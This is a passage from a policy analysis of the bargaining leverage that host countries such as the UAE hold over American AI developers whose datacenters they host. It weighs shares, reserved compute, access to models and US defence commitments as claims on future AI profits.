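A host could ask for shares instead of rent, but its leverage over one site is small compared with the value of the whole company. The UAE might get about $1.6 billion by threatening OpenAI's first gigawatt, according to the earlier estimate, and only if it lost no rent and expected mild retaliation. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that would buy about 0.1 percent of OpenAI. To win a large stake, a host would need to hold a much larger share of the developer's compute.

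Shares also bring little control. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. MGX could therefore get richer as Anthropic grows, but it could not make the company build in Abu Dhabi or supply its newest model there.

American courts can enforce a shareholder's rights against a company, which makes a share more dependable than a promise between governments, but they offer less protection if Washington changes the rules. A president could freeze Emirati shares in an emergency, and Congress could dilute every investor's stake by creating new shares for the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) lists Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a US sovereign wealth fund among the political developments facing Anthropic. If a law gave such a fund enough new shares to own half the company, a 1.1 percent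 stake would shrink to 0.55 percent.

Washington's power to freeze a host's shares in the developer helps deter the host from seizing a datacenter. Suppose a host owned shares worth $20 billion and expected a five-year freeze. If the price did not change, the delay would cost it about 41 percent of their value at a δ of 0.9, or $8.2 billion. That is more than the $5 billion or so needed to prevent the seizure in the three-year example. But because Washington can freeze the shares, the host can't rely on them to secure its future. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the host could also sell some of them before a seizure.

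### Compute, models and defence

A host could also ask for a lasting right to use compute or models, or for military protection. The table gives rough judgements of how secure each claim would be.

| Claim | Who could cancel it | Cost of cancelling | Would the host lose it by seizing a site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in American developers | Washington | Frightens other foreign investors | Probably, at least for a time |
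| Reserved chips in the host country | Washington, by blocking replacements | Lost chip sales, and a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips | Not the chips already there |
| Reserved compute abroad | The site's owner or its government | Damages, and other customers' trust | Probably |
| Access to American models | The developer or Washington | Lost revenue, and other governments' trust | Almost certainly |
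| American defence commitment | Washington | Alarms other allies and may endanger US bases | Probably |

Chips located in the host country and reserved for its use are the hardest kind of share for anyone else to take away. G42, for example, reportedly has a claim to a fifth of the UAE's annual chip imports, but that claim lasts only if new chips keep arriving. A fixed number of chips would become a smaller part of the world's compute every year, so a host would do better to ask for a percentage of each new delivery.

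A host can get compute abroad by investing in datacenters there. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the French AI developer Mistral plan up to 3 GW of datacenter capacity in France, and Varghese reports that Mistral will get priority access. A Gulf government could ask for similar priority at the sites it finances. Washington could not freeze a French datacenter the way it could freeze shares in New York, although it could still restrict the chips. The host would then depend on France for this compute, just as OpenAI would depend on the UAE.

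Compute contracts can be ended at short notice. PitchBook (2026) describes a large agreement under which Anthropic rents computing capacity from xAI, its competitor. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. A host that wanted compute for twenty years would need much stronger terms.

Access to models is easier to arrange. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42 covers government, businesses and schools in the UAE, and that the two companies will also build AI products for large Emirati organisations. Although five years is long for an AI contract, it is short for a country planning for life after oil. A useful guarantee would also have to cover future models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that Washington can interrupt access within a day,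 whatever a developer has promised.

Having the machines inside the country does not solve this problem if the developer keeps the key to the weights abroad. A stronger guarantee would let the host use a stored copy of the model if the developer stopped serving it. Developers would probably refuse, because someone could steal the copy.

A US defence commitment would give the host no direct share of AI's profits, but it could help protect the wealth the host already has. The next president can drop a president's promise, but a treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon. Neither would protect the host's other claims from the United States itself, the country most able to cancel them.

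A host could reduce its risk by holding several kinds of claim in different countries. The UAE is partly doing this by investing in three rival American developers and in France. Holding stakes in three American companies would protect it if one failed, but Washington could freeze all three stakes at once.

### Would an open threat drive developers away?

A host that threatened one developer would warn all the others, as China did when it cut off Nexperia's customers. Abu Dhabi would have a lot to lose, because it still needs tenants for most of its campus.

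Competition between hosts also limits what each can charge. Carnegie estimated before the war that a gigawatt of datacenter capacity in the UAE was worth about $3.5 billion more than one in the United States. A developer with a free choice would build elsewhere if the UAE asked for more than that over the life of the site. Just Security noted that other countries, such as those in Southeast Asia, might copy the Gulf's approach of courting both Washington and Beijing while offering energy and faster permits. More hosts would lower prices for developers, unless the hosts formed a group like OPEC.

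The evidence from the war is mixed. In March 2026 the American envoy Steve Witkoff warned of a "risk premium" on building in the region because of the danger to infrastructure. Ma, who teaches at New York University and writes about sovereign wealth funds, argued in Semafor that the Gulf had passed the test. Only three of its 233 datacenters had been hit, and within about a week the investment firm Brookfield had confirmed a $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund. But Brookfield was already committed to the region, and its quick public statement is weak evidence of how new tenants would react to a threat from the host itself.

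Hosts may still remain valuable because developers need so much electricity. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. PitchBook's highest estimate for an emergency move is $5 billion, about 1 percent of the $417 billion in leases, so Anthropic could afford to leave one site but would have difficulty finding another with enough power.

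Leicht thinks a host's lasting advantage is that it can install chips cheaply and quickly while other countries run short of power or political support for datacenters. He estimated that in the best case the UAE might hold 5 to 10 percent of the world's compute, which would make it comparable to a major OPEC member. The UAE could also sell compute at a high price to countries that had fallen behind in AI, so it would not depend entirely on American tenants.

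The Gulf deals could prolong this advantage. Just Security warned that American companies may push less hard for faster permits and more power at home if they can build abroad.

A host can also benefit without making threats. A developer that knows the host could cut the power may offer better terms before being asked, which is the implicit leverage Aschenbrenner warned about. OpenAI's recent agreements in Abu Dhabi would fit this explanation, but they would also fit an ordinary search for customers and money. Implicit leverage leaves little evidence, so people outside the negotiations can't easily tell which explanation is right.

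### What if the leader no longer needs the host?

A shortage of electricity protects a host only while it lasts. Very capable AI might help the United States build power plants faster or get more from each chip. Washington could then move the computing home and cancel the host's claims with little to fear. The host could still seize the old machines, but by then they might be worth very little.

A much stronger United States could also retake a seized datacenter by force or destroy it. Iran has shown that drones can destroy one. In the three-year example, a 51 percent chance that the United States would destroy the site before the host could use it would reduce the expected value of a seizure from $10 billion to $4.9 billion. The host would then be roughly indifferent between seizing the site and leaving it alone.

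That threat has its own credibility problem. The United States has troops in the UAE, and bombing a datacenter there would destroy American property and probably end the alliance. Washington might still do it if it believed the host was about to give a dangerous model to China, but probably not over a rent dispute.

Force would therefore do more to prevent a seizure than to make the relationship fair afterwards. A host's claims would survive a very large American lead only if the United States still found it worthwhile to honour them. Washington might do so to reassure other foreign investors, or because American courts and voters expected it to. A lead that large has no close precedent, so this is speculation.

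### Would other countries gain?

Even if Abu Dhabi succeeded, poorer countries would have trouble copying it. Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage nearly $6 trillion, according to Ma, and can buy shares whether or not their governments host datacenters. Just Security points out that Brazil, India and Mexico lack the funds and the authoritarian governments that let the Gulf states move quickly.

A country with cheap power but little money could still ask for shares or compute as part of the rent. It would have the best chance before construction, when the developer still needs its permission and neither side has to threaten the other. It might have more leverage once the site is running, but making the demand then would give the developer a reason to build its next site elsewhere.

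The UAE would not have to share its gains either. If it restricted compute to raise the price, countries without datacenters would pay more and the UAE would keep the profit. It could instead reserve cheap compute for poorer countries, but custody would not oblige it to.
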